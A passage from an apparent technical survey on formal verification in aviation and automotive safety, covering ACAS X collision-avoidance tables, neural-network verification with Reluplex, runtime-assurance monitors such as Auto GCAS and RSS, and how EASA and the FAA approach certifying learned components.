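At a climb rate of 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute) and a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the pilot must start climbing at least 3,700 feet away. Like the inequality for the water tank, this condition covers infinitely many cases. Jeannin's team also proved conditions for more realistic motion, in which pilots need time to react and aircraft need time to change vertical speed.

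The team then compared these regions with a development version of the real table and found counterexamples, states in which the table's advisory conflicted with the theorem. In these states, a pilot could obey the advisory and still come too close to an intruder whose behavior fits the theorem's assumptions. An accident may still be avoided, because ACAS X updates its advisory every second and may strengthen or reverse it in time. The comparison was useful because the FAA was still developing the system and engineers could change the table.

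### From gigabytes to megabytes

The horizontal table for ACAS Xu is too large for many aircraft computers. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give its grid: 10 values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, 41 distances, 39 bearings, 39 relative headings and 12 speeds for each aircraft. That makes

10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states.

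There are five such tables, one for each previous advisory, and each lists five costs per state. Together they hold about 2.24 billion numbers, which take up 2.2 GB at one byte each or 4.5 GB at two. Katz and colleagues give their size as over 2 GB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory for the tables, whereas recent flight management computers from GE have 512 MB.

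In 2016 engineers proposed training a neural network to approximate the costs. They later divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time interval. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 nodes and five outputs, which comes to 13,305 adjustable numbers. Together, the 45 networks have about 600,000 of these numbers, or one for roughly every 3,750 costs in the table, and they take up 2.4 MB at four bytes per number.

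How much the networks lose through compression depends on the measure. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, found that the networks performed as well as the table in simulated encounters. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the earlier networks with the tables state by state. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time when the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time when it was a turn.

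Both results can be right, because a network that advises a weak left turn where the table advises a strong one disagrees with the table, but the encounter may still end safely. A certifier would still have good reason to worry about a network that departs from its specification most often when the aircraft has to manoeuvre.

Boniol and colleagues shrink the table without a network by converting it into a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the state, in which identical parts appear only once. For one of the five tables, the diagram has 483,638 nodes in place of nearly 90 million entries, and it always gives exactly the table's advisory. Some of the saving comes from dropping the costs and keeping only the best advisory for each state. Three bits are enough to distinguish five advisories, so even without the diagram, a plain list for all 449 million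 states would take up 168 MB and fit into the GE computer. But without the costs, the system can no longer interpolate them between grid points, as the original design does.

### How Reluplex works

Katz and colleagues at Stanford University tested Reluplex, a constraint solver for neural networks, on the 45 networks. Each hidden node in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies the function ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*). If the sum is positive, the node is active and passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise, the node is inactive and passes on zero.

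Fixing every node as active or inactive turns the network into a set of linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, can search for a violation. But a network with 300 nodes has 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, as many as the railway station with 300 true-or-false variables. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method needs exponential time in the worst case.

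Reluplex postpones the choice between active and inactive for as long as it can. Katz and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input *x*, two hidden nodes and one output *y*. Each node has a value before the ReLU (*b*) and one after it (*f*):

*b*₁ = *x*, *b*₂ = −*x*, *y* = *f*₁ + *f*₂.

Suppose the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. The solver sets everything to zero and repairs one violation at a time:

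1. The output is too small, so the solver raises *y* to 0.5, and *f*₁ to 0.5 to match.
2. Now *f*₁ is 0.5 while *b*₁ is 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the solver raises *b*₁ to 0.5.
3. Since *b*₁ = *x*, the input becomes 0.5, and *b*₂ becomes −0.5.
4. The second node is inactive, so *f*₂ = 0 is correct. Everything is now consistent, and *x* = 0.5 is the answer.

The solver never had to consider the cases separately, but it must if the question changes to whether an input between −0.4 and 0.4 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Each node can output up to 0.4, so the limits alone would allow a sum of 0.8. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the first node is active. If it is active, *x* is not negative, the second node outputs zero, and *y* = *x* is at most 0.4. If it is inactive, *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 0.4. This proves that the output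 can never reach 0.5.

In this example too, splitting on one node settled the other, and this effect makes Reluplex practical. Reluplex splits on a node only after five failed repairs. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the nodes often settled all the rest. Earlier tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

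| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
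| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that engineers had already seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" can never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues examined the failures and decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which means the specification was at fault.

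Reluplex was a large advance, and researchers have since verified much larger networks. But in 2017 Reluplex could not have earned certification credit for an aircraft under DO-333, which accepts only sound methods. It used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

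Even a sound proof of all ten properties would not show that the aircraft avoid each other. Suppose an intruder is directly ahead and the network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. It never outputs "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the property in the second row of the table. But each 3-degree turn cancels the one before, so the aircraft weaves along its original course and hits the intruder.

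Proofs about single outputs are open-loop. A closed-loop proof also covers the motion of both aircraft as the network issues advisories from one second to the next. Closed-loop proofs are much harder because the uncertainty in the computed positions grows with every step, and each new advisory can send the aircraft in a different direction. In 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted that nobody had proved that the 45 networks prevent a collision from every starting position.

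Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched backwards from collisions. They rounded the state before passing it to the network. Rounding divides the possible states into cells, each with a single advisory. Starting with the cells in which the aircraft collide, they looked for every cell that could lead there in one step, then repeated the search from those cells. If the search runs out of earlier cells before it reaches the start of an encounter, the rounded system is safe. If it reaches the start, the collision may be real or a result of the rounding, so Bak and Tran made the cells smaller until they found collisions that also happened with the original networks.

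The analysis assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies in a straight line. These assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but they make the counterexamples more convincing because the networks failed even under nearly ideal conditions. The collisions involved the early prototype, so they do not show that the table in the later standard is unsafe.

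Verification has been more successful for simpler systems. Christensen and colleagues report that Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop avoidance properties in 2019 for HCAS and VCAS, two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. HCAS handles turns, with both aircraft's speeds fixed, and VCAS handles climbs and descents. Christensen and colleagues also report that a 2023 comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance found none that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

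### Storing the network's mistakes

Another approach leaves the network's mistakes in place and corrects them with a small extra table, called a safety net. Engineers compare the network with the original table in advance and store the table's output in the safety net wherever the two disagree. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there. The combination matches the original table however poor the network is, though a poor network needs a larger safety net.

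The guarantee depends on how engineers compare the network with the table. Suppose the table has entries for intruders at 1,000 and 1,500 feet. Checking only the grid points tests the network at those two distances but not at 1,250 feet. A proof over boxes shows that the network never gives an advisory inconsistent with the table at any distance from 1,000 to 1,500 feet and any angle in a similar range.

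Damour, De Grancey and colleagues carried out the first study of the design in 2021, and Christensen and colleagues summarise its method and results. The 2021 team fixed both speeds, set the time to loss of vertical separation to zero, and divided the resulting slice of the ACAS Xu table into 304,000 boxes. An abstract interpretation tool settled the easy boxes, and the team passed the rest to Reluplex and a similar solver. Two network designs agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of cases, and their safety nets needed only 162 and 39 kB.

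The networks reportedly took up 122 and 218 MB. The 122 MB figure is much larger than the 2.4 MB calculated above for 45 networks with layers of the same width, and it may be a mistake or include something other than the network's weights.

Christensen and colleagues used grid points instead and covered every time step in HCAS and VCAS:

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
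| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Their system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point before doing anything else, so the network never receives an unchecked input. The resulting advice is coarser than what the original table gives by interpolation, particularly at long range, where neighbouring points in HCAS are up to 8,000 feet apart.

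Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB for the full ACAS Xu table and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS. This comparison overstates the hybrid's savings, because HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points in total and the full table has 449 million. A plain list that stores each point's advisory in one byte would give exactly the same advice as the hybrid, because both round to the grid. It would need about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, much less than the hybrids. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more efficient storage could bring VCAS down to about 20 MiB, but storing two advisories per byte would also halve the list. They acknowledge that the sizes they report do not represent a production system. The case for a network might be stronger at full scale, but these results do not show that it saves any memory.

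The hybrid makes a more persuasive case for certification because engineers have checked every input that the network can receive, so they do not have to show how it generalises to new ones. One such argument about ACAS Xu uses a framework from the group drafting ED-324, a planned standard for learned components in aircraft. But if the table's advisory is unsafe in some state, as in the counterexamples from 2015, the hybrid will give the same advisory.

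### What the authorities have approved

In October 2018, RTCA published DO-385, the standard for ACAS Xa and a variant for closely spaced parallel approaches. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), known as DO-386, has 1,935 pages, and its second volume describes the algorithm in detail. These standards define what the equipment must do, but a manufacturer still has to get each product approved.

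The FAA opened ACAS Xa to applications in February 2020. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an agency presentation (Maggard, 2023), reports that nobody had applied three and a half years later. Since March 2025, European Union rules have allowed airliners to carry ACAS Xa instead of the latest TCAS (European Union, 2025). An FAA status report (2026) shows that the agency adopted DO-386 for ACAS Xu in a technical order signed in late February 2026.

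In June 2026, ACAS Xa had approval for European airspace, but no aircraft there carried it, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). The manufacturer ACSS planned to certify ACAS Xu equipment in 2027. It did not expect ACAS Xa to enter service before 2035 to 2040 unless Congress intervened, because the FAA requires it only on entirely new aircraft types. Two bills that followed the 2025 midair collision near Washington could bring that date forward.

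Almost certainly, no approved version contains a neural network. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, describes the logic as a numeric lookup table, and Boniol and colleagues still treated networks as a proposal in April 2026. No ACAS Xu product has approval, so "standardised" would describe the tables more accurately than "certified", the word Boniol and colleagues use. Engineers compute the table by solving a model of the airspace, without training a network, so The Air Current's description of the databases as "developed with machine learning" is confusing.

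A manufacturer could still propose a neural network for ACAS Xu. DO-385 lets manufacturers depart from some of its technical requirements if they demonstrate equivalent performance and their equipment still works with other manufacturers' equipment. The manufacturer would have to satisfy the rules for level B software, which the FAA requires wherever a fault could cause a missing or incorrect advisory without warning. It would also need a financial motive, as Airbus had for unit proof. But a network would add certification work to save memory, and a manufacturer can save memory in simpler ways or buy more.

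### Entries in the record

The count excludes the optimised table and the neural network because they are designs, not formal methods. The proofs about them have separate entries because the proofs establish different properties.

Jeannin's team applied its proofs to a development version of the real table, which barely qualifies the work for stage 3. The other proofs cover prototype networks or simplified systems and stay at stage 2. For properties of single outputs, the start date is 2010, when researchers published a solver-based method for networks with at most 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex followed in 2017. Work on all four methods is recent enough that they count as censored cases.

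| Method | First published | First certified deployment | Lag in years | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a table's advisories avoid collisions | 2015 or earlier | None evident | 11 or more and still open | 3?, tried on a development version |
| Proof of properties of a network's outputs (Reluplex) | 2010 | None evident | 16 and still open | 2, benchmark |
| Closed-loop proof about a network that steers an aircraft | 2019 or earlier | None evident | 7 or more and still open | 2, benchmark |
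| Proof that a network with stored corrections matches its table | 2021 | None evident | 5 and still open | 2, benchmark |
| ACAS X table from a Markov decision process | 2011 or earlier | Not applicable | Not applicable | Standardised, but outside the count |
| Neural-network compression of the table | 2016 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Prototype, outside the count |

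## Verified monitors that guard an unverified controller

Neural networks that steer aircraft are hard to prove safe, partly because the proof has to cover every advisory a network might give. Runtime assurance avoids this by leaving the complex controller unproved and putting a simple monitor between it and the machine. The monitor lets safe commands through and otherwise hands control to a backup controller, so a proof needs to cover only the monitor, the backup and the physics. The best-known example, a system that stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, has saved at least 13 pilots. But the US Air Force seems to have accepted it based on simulations and flight tests, without a proof.

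### The safe set, the backup and the switch

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a car heading for a wall to distinguish allowed states from safe ones. The allowed set *A* contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall. The safe set *S* contains only the states from which the backup controller can still prevent a crash. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is in *A* but not in *S*, because no brakes can stop it in time.

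Engineers have to prove that the backup works from every state in which it might receive control. For every starting state in *S*,

*x*(*t*) ∈ *S* ⊆ *A* for all *t* ≥ 0,

where *x*(*t*) is the state after the backup has been in control for a time *t*. At each check, the monitor predicts where the complex controller's command would take the car by the next check. If that state is in *S*, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over. A car that starts in *S* therefore never leaves it. The argument assumes nothing about the complex controller, which can be a neural network, a person or a program that changes every week, and nobody has to repeat the proof after an update.

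Suppose the car approaches the wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The backup cuts the throttle at once, but the brakes take half a second to act and then slow the car by 8 m/s². The car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 m

to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the complex controller could accelerate at, say, 3 m/s² until the next check. The car would cover another 2.0 m and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 35.9 m to stop. To be safe whatever the controller does, the monitor has to switch when the wall is closer than 37.9 m.

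The result holds only if the brakes perform as assumed. On a wet road where braking reaches only 4 m/s², a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s would still hit the wall at about 13 m/s.

For an aircraft, engineers often cannot write *S* as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that the path stays clear and ends somewhere known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that checking only separate points along the path is not strictly a proof, although finer steps or extra margins can fix this.

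A barrier-function filter works more gently than a switch. It uses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* + *αh* ≥ 0.

For a car whose brakes act instantly, *h* is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. With *α* = 1 per second, the filter prevents a car travelling at 20 m/s from accelerating once it is within 45 m of the wall. At that speed, it requires braking at 4 m/s² at 35 m and at the full 8 m/s² at 25 m. This gradual braking gives passengers a smoother ride, but the filter intervenes earlier.

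### From Simplex to a drone standard

The switching design is called the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software while it was running. If the new version misbehaved, a simpler, more trusted one took over.

Aviation got a standard for the idea about 20 years later, when the standards body ASTM published F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017). It covered only drones and was meant for applicants to use as a means of compliance. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) extended it to other aircraft and to functions not developed under traditional aerospace processes, and offers runtime assurance as an "alternative to design-time assurance". An FAA employee and a Boeing engineer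 helped write the paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues that explains the thinking behind the revision, so the regulator was at least involved.

No approval that relied on F3269 is evident. Even if one exists, it may not count as a certified deployment of a formal method, because an applicant could verify a simple monitor with ordinary reviews and tests. A slide in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), which applies the standard to learned components, recommends only that the architecture "ideally" be formally verified.

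### The F-16's ground collision system

Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Air Force Magazine reports that the F-16 had already received six warning systems, with no change in the accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the warnings, and others often ignored the systems or switched them off because the warnings came too early.

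The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the aircraft itself. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, the system reduces the terrain ahead to a profile of its highest points and continually predicts the path of one fixed recovery, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and then pulls up at 5 g. If that path, with its safety margin, touches the profile, the system flies the recovery.

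A fixed altitude would be a worse trigger. An aircraft at 250 m/s that pulls out with a net 4 g loses about 210 m in a 30-degree dive but about 800 m in a 60-degree dive. An altitude that is safe for steep dives would cause many needless recoveries in shallow dives.

By 2009, engineers had spent 22 years developing the system on a test F-16, according to Skoog in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The test aircraft made over 2,500 automatic recoveries, and in 1995 the system saved it from a real crash. A serious effort to put the system into service began only in 2007, after a Pentagon directive to reduce accidents. The Air Force began installing it in September 2014, and the first save in service came that November.

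In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures but still describes a 2020 installation as a future event, so the true total is probably higher by now. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, about five years earlier than planned, and Israel is about to install it on its F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S.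 Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will also adopt it.

The engineers who designed Auto GCAS worked hard to prevent nuisance activations, which are recoveries the pilot did not need. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, usually about 1.5 seconds before it would have been too late. Auto GCAS was designed to wait until only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remained. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin publicise the saves but not the number of needless recoveries, so it is hard to tell how well the design prevented them in service.

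Little of the evidence seems to have been formal. Skoog's test plan was to simulate every run before flying it at a mountain, with at least four seconds to spare at the beginning and 1.5 seconds at the end. The flights checked the simulation and supplied data where the simulation was poor. The programme was thorough, but it could not show that the recovery works from every state in which the system might take over.

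### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver assistance systems, proposed a formal rulebook for automated cars in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A planner, which may be a learned component, chooses what to do, and RSS checks whether the situation is dangerous and how the car then has to respond. Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

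*d* = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*).

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *w* is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time. The car behind may accelerate at up to *a* before it responds, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The car in front brakes no harder than *B*. If these assumptions are true and the car behind always responds as required, it never hits the car in front.

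With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of one second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 56.5 m. If the car behind must also brake at 8 m/s², the minimum falls to 26 m. The theorem holds in both cases, so someone still has to decide which assumed values are reasonable on a public road.

Standards bodies took up the idea without making it compulsory. A voluntary standard based on RSS, adopted by a Chinese industry alliance, took effect in 2020. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model should include, but does not specify their values or which model to use. UN Regulation 157, under which authorities approve automated lane keeping, sets following distances and compares the system with a careful human driver, but does not require RSS.

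Mobileye uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in driver assistance systems, but the human driver remains responsible in those systems, so approval hardly depends on RSS's safety theorem. A driverless vehicle with Mobileye's system, such as Volkswagen's ID. Buzz van, would more likely be the first certified deployment of RSS.

### Do monitors arrive sooner than proofs of the controller?

Hobbs and colleagues call runtime assurance a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers. The record in flight control partly supports them. Auto GCAS, a runtime assurance system, entered service after about 27 years, while adaptive controllers with a stability proof have no evident certified deployment after more than 46. But 27 years is slow compared with the B method, which took about ten.

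Auto GCAS also had an easier job than a monitor for an unverified controller would have. The Air Force already trusted its pilots to fly, so any crash the system prevented was a gain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, it can prevent 98% of fatal crashes of this kind. That rate would be far too low for a monitor that has to make an untrusted controller acceptable.

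Suppose a learned controller in an airliner steers towards the ground once in 1,000 flight hours. Civil aviation allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion hours, so the monitor may fail at most once in a million interventions. Even if all 2,500 test recoveries had succeeded, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 800. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Testing alone is therefore impractical, so a proof could earn certification credit here.

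Railways and nuclear plants already use verified monitors. On Paris Metro Line 14, software verified with the B method enforces the safety limits and can apply the emergency brake, while less critical software drives the train. At the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, the regulator would not accept the reactor's emergency shutdown computers until engineers had compared mathematical tables of the requirements with tables derived from the code, largely by hand. The plant received its licence in about 1990. In both cases the fallback is simple, since a train can stop and a reactor can shut down. Monitors seem to reach deployment sooner when the fallback is simple or when people already accept the controller being guarded, and neither is true of a neural network flying an airliner.

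### Bad sensors, needless takeovers and nowhere to stop

A monitor relies on sensor readings. If the car's sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 5 m, the monitor switches when the wall is really 32.9 m away, and the car hits it at almost 6 m/s. Engineers can add the largest expected error to the margin, but this doesn't work for a camera that may miss the wall entirely, because its error has no useful upper limit.

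Auto GCAS checks that its data keep arriving and are plausible, and it does not act if a subsystem it needs has failed. This makes sense with a pilot on board, because the aircraft is then no worse off than it would be without Auto GCAS. If a monitor guarding an unverified controller did the same, the aircraft would lose its only verified protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to perception, the part of the system that recognises obstacles, and lets the learned and safety components cooperate on that task.

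Larger margins cause more needless takeovers. A monitor that always assumes wet-road braking has to start braking 63.7 m away instead of 37.9 m, even on dry days. Auto GCAS offers pilots a second mode for low flying, with smaller margins and less protection. A related design, Neural Simplex, passes some information from the safe controller to the complex one to make fallbacks rarer. False alarms are more acceptable in lift doors, where reopening for nobody is a minor annoyance, than in a fighter, where pulling up for no reason can ruin a mission.

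The hardest objection to answer is that some machines have no safe state to fall back to. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, though they can circle in a holding pattern, and spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the recovery. Fallbacks can also conflict, since pulling up to avoid the ground may cause a collision with another aircraft. The Air Force laboratory therefore developed a combined system that handles both dangers, but this costs more and takes longer than separate monitors, which are easier to verify one by one.

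Another approach is to keep the last escape path that the monitor checked. The backup controller then doesn't have to find a new path every time, and engineers don't have to prove that it always can. This works well near a wall but less well in traffic, where other vehicles may have moved into the path since the monitor checked it.

### Checking learned certificates during operation

Finding the function *h* for a complicated machine is difficult, so researchers now train neural networks to do it. The trained network is called a neural certificate, but it proves nothing until someone has verified it. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested neural certificates on a simulation of one satellite approaching another. Full verification in advance took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of eight nodes and 253 seconds for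 one with four layers. For eight layers of 16 nodes, verification had produced no result after two hours.

The monitor checks only the part of the certificate it needs next. At each step, it computes every state the satellite could reach within a set time. If any of those states is unsafe, the monitor looks for the edge of the certified region and verifies the certificate there, piece by piece. Each piece is easy to check because, as with Reluplex, every node is fixed as active or inactive within it. If a piece fails the check, the monitor triggers a fail-safe.

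The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. But the theorem requires every check to finish in time, and a low average doesn't guarantee that. The monitor also gives more warnings when it looks further ahead. For the eight-layer certificate, it flagged 5 of 323 runs when it looked four seconds ahead and 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means only that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, so many of these interruptions may have been unnecessary. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that a fail-safe may react too late if the satellite is already near the edge. The fail-safe still needs a proof that it works from wherever it takes over.

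### Entries in the record

Auto GCAS is not counted because its acceptance does not appear to have depended on a proof. F3269 is a standard and has no entry of its own. The software on Line 14 is already recorded under the B method. Darlington gets an entry because the regulator insisted on the mathematical comparison, though the start date is uncertain.

Engineers have tried Simplex designs on real vehicles, but it is unclear how many of those designs had a complete proof. Barrier-function filters run on laboratory robots, so they qualify for stage 3.

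| Method | First published | First certified deployment | Lag in years | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of requirement and program tables for shutdown software | 1980? | 1990?, Darlington | 10? | 4, accepted |
| Simplex with a proved backup and switching rule | 1996? | None evident? | 30? and still open | 3?, tried on real vehicles |
| Barrier-function filter | 2014? | None evident | 12? and still open | 3, tried on robots |
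| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 2017 | None evident? | 9 and still open? | 3, though in commercial use |
| Checking of learned certificates during operation | 2025 | None evident | 1 and still open | 2, benchmark |
| Auto GCAS | About 1987 | Not applicable (in service since 2014) | Not applicable | In routine use, but outside the count |

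## How regulators approve learned components today

A manufacturer can use a monitor to avoid proving anything about a learned component, or it can ask an authority to accept the component itself. Authorities in medicine and road transport have allowed learned components into service for years, and formal proof has played no visible part in their decisions. Aviation authorities are open to proofs about neural networks as evidence, but as of late 2026 there appears to be no certified aircraft product that contains a neural network.

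### Why the ordinary evidence does not fit

Engineers cannot trace requirements to the weights of a trained network, so they cannot establish the traceability from requirements to code that DO-178C relies on. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that coverage analysis stops working too. A network's program is mostly a loop that multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, so a single test case can run all of it and reach 100% coverage. In ordinary software, low coverage can reveal code that no requirement calls for, but it can't reveal a network's unwanted behaviour in this way, because that behaviour appears only for certain inputs and has no separate lines of code.

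The FAA accepts this and writes on its *Technical Discipline* page that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". EASA agrees, so the two authorities differ mainly on what to do next.

### Learning assurance

EASA uses learning assurance, which requires the applicant to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements and handles inputs it has not seen before.

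For a network that suggests a cruising altitude from the aircraft's weight, the air temperature and the wind, for example, the applicant first declares the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network may operate. The applicant then collects data from that whole domain, checks them for gaps and wrong labels, and sets some aside. Engineers train the network on the rest, freeze it, and measure its errors on the data they set aside. Then they move it to the aircraft's computer and show that the move has not degraded it.

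Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins Aerospace, separates three properties that this evidence should establish:

- Generalisation is about inputs inside the domain that fall between the training examples.
- Stability means that a small change in the input does not cause a large change in the output. A temperature reading of −50.1 °C instead of −50.0 °C should not move the suggested altitude by 4,000 feet.
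- Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the domain, such as an unusually heavy aircraft on an unusually hot day.

One of EASA's objectives calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds". The simplest bound comes from statistics. If a network makes no error in *n* independent test cases that resemble real service, then with 95% confidence its error rate is below about 3/*n*. For large aircraft, the authorities also give rough limits on how often a failure of each severity may happen. Putting the two together, with one flight hour as one test case, gives the amount of faultless testing that would be necessary if testing were the only evidence:

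| Level | Approximate limit on failures | Faultless flight hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| C | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| B | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| A | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion |

These limits apply to whole systems, and DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software. An applicant can also add a second system to catch the network's errors. Even so, the table shows why levels C and D are easier places to start. A simulator can produce 300,000 hours fairly easily, but 30 million hours is about 3,400 years of flying, and a simulator would have to be extremely accurate for that many hours to be meaningful evidence.

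EASA has said it will at first accept only applications in which no learned component is at level A or B, and only networks trained offline on labelled examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. EASA also makes no allowance for a network being a small part of a larger system. If the function is at level C, the network has to meet level C in full.

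### EASA writes the rules first

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and its first concept paper, which set out what it would expect from applicants, in 2021. It has not yet adopted binding rules. It published its first proposal for them, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. This notice of proposed amendment contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act and should make it easier to extend the framework to other areas of aviation.

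The proposal is not yet final. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will then apply the general framework to individual domains.

On 3 June 2026 the agency also released the third issue of its concept paper for comment. EASA (2026) describes it as the last issue planned under the current roadmap. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. It also covers "advanced automation", where the responsible person may be remote or absent.

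EASA's AI levels, 0 to 3, grade how work is divided between the person and the machine. They are separate from assurance levels A to E, which grade the harm from a failure. An assistant at AI level 1 could belong at assurance level B if a pilot might get into danger by following its bad advice. So the wider scope of the 2026 paper does not by itself allow systems whose failure would do more harm, and in its announcement EASA mentioned no change to the exclusion of levels A and B.

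Applicants can seek approval before the rules are final, because EASA can attach special conditions based on the concept papers to an individual project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that several manufacturers have applied this way. They also say that EASA is exploring runtime monitors, automated test generation and formal analysis of networks as acceptable means of compliance. An applicant may therefore offer a proof, but none of the objectives Bezzecchi and colleagues describe requires one.

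EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, lists the evidence a regulator should ask about. The list covers the choice and labelling of data, tests in normal and abnormal conditions, performance, robustness, the human role, and monitoring after the system enters service, but it does not mention proof. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little.

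### The FAA starts from applications

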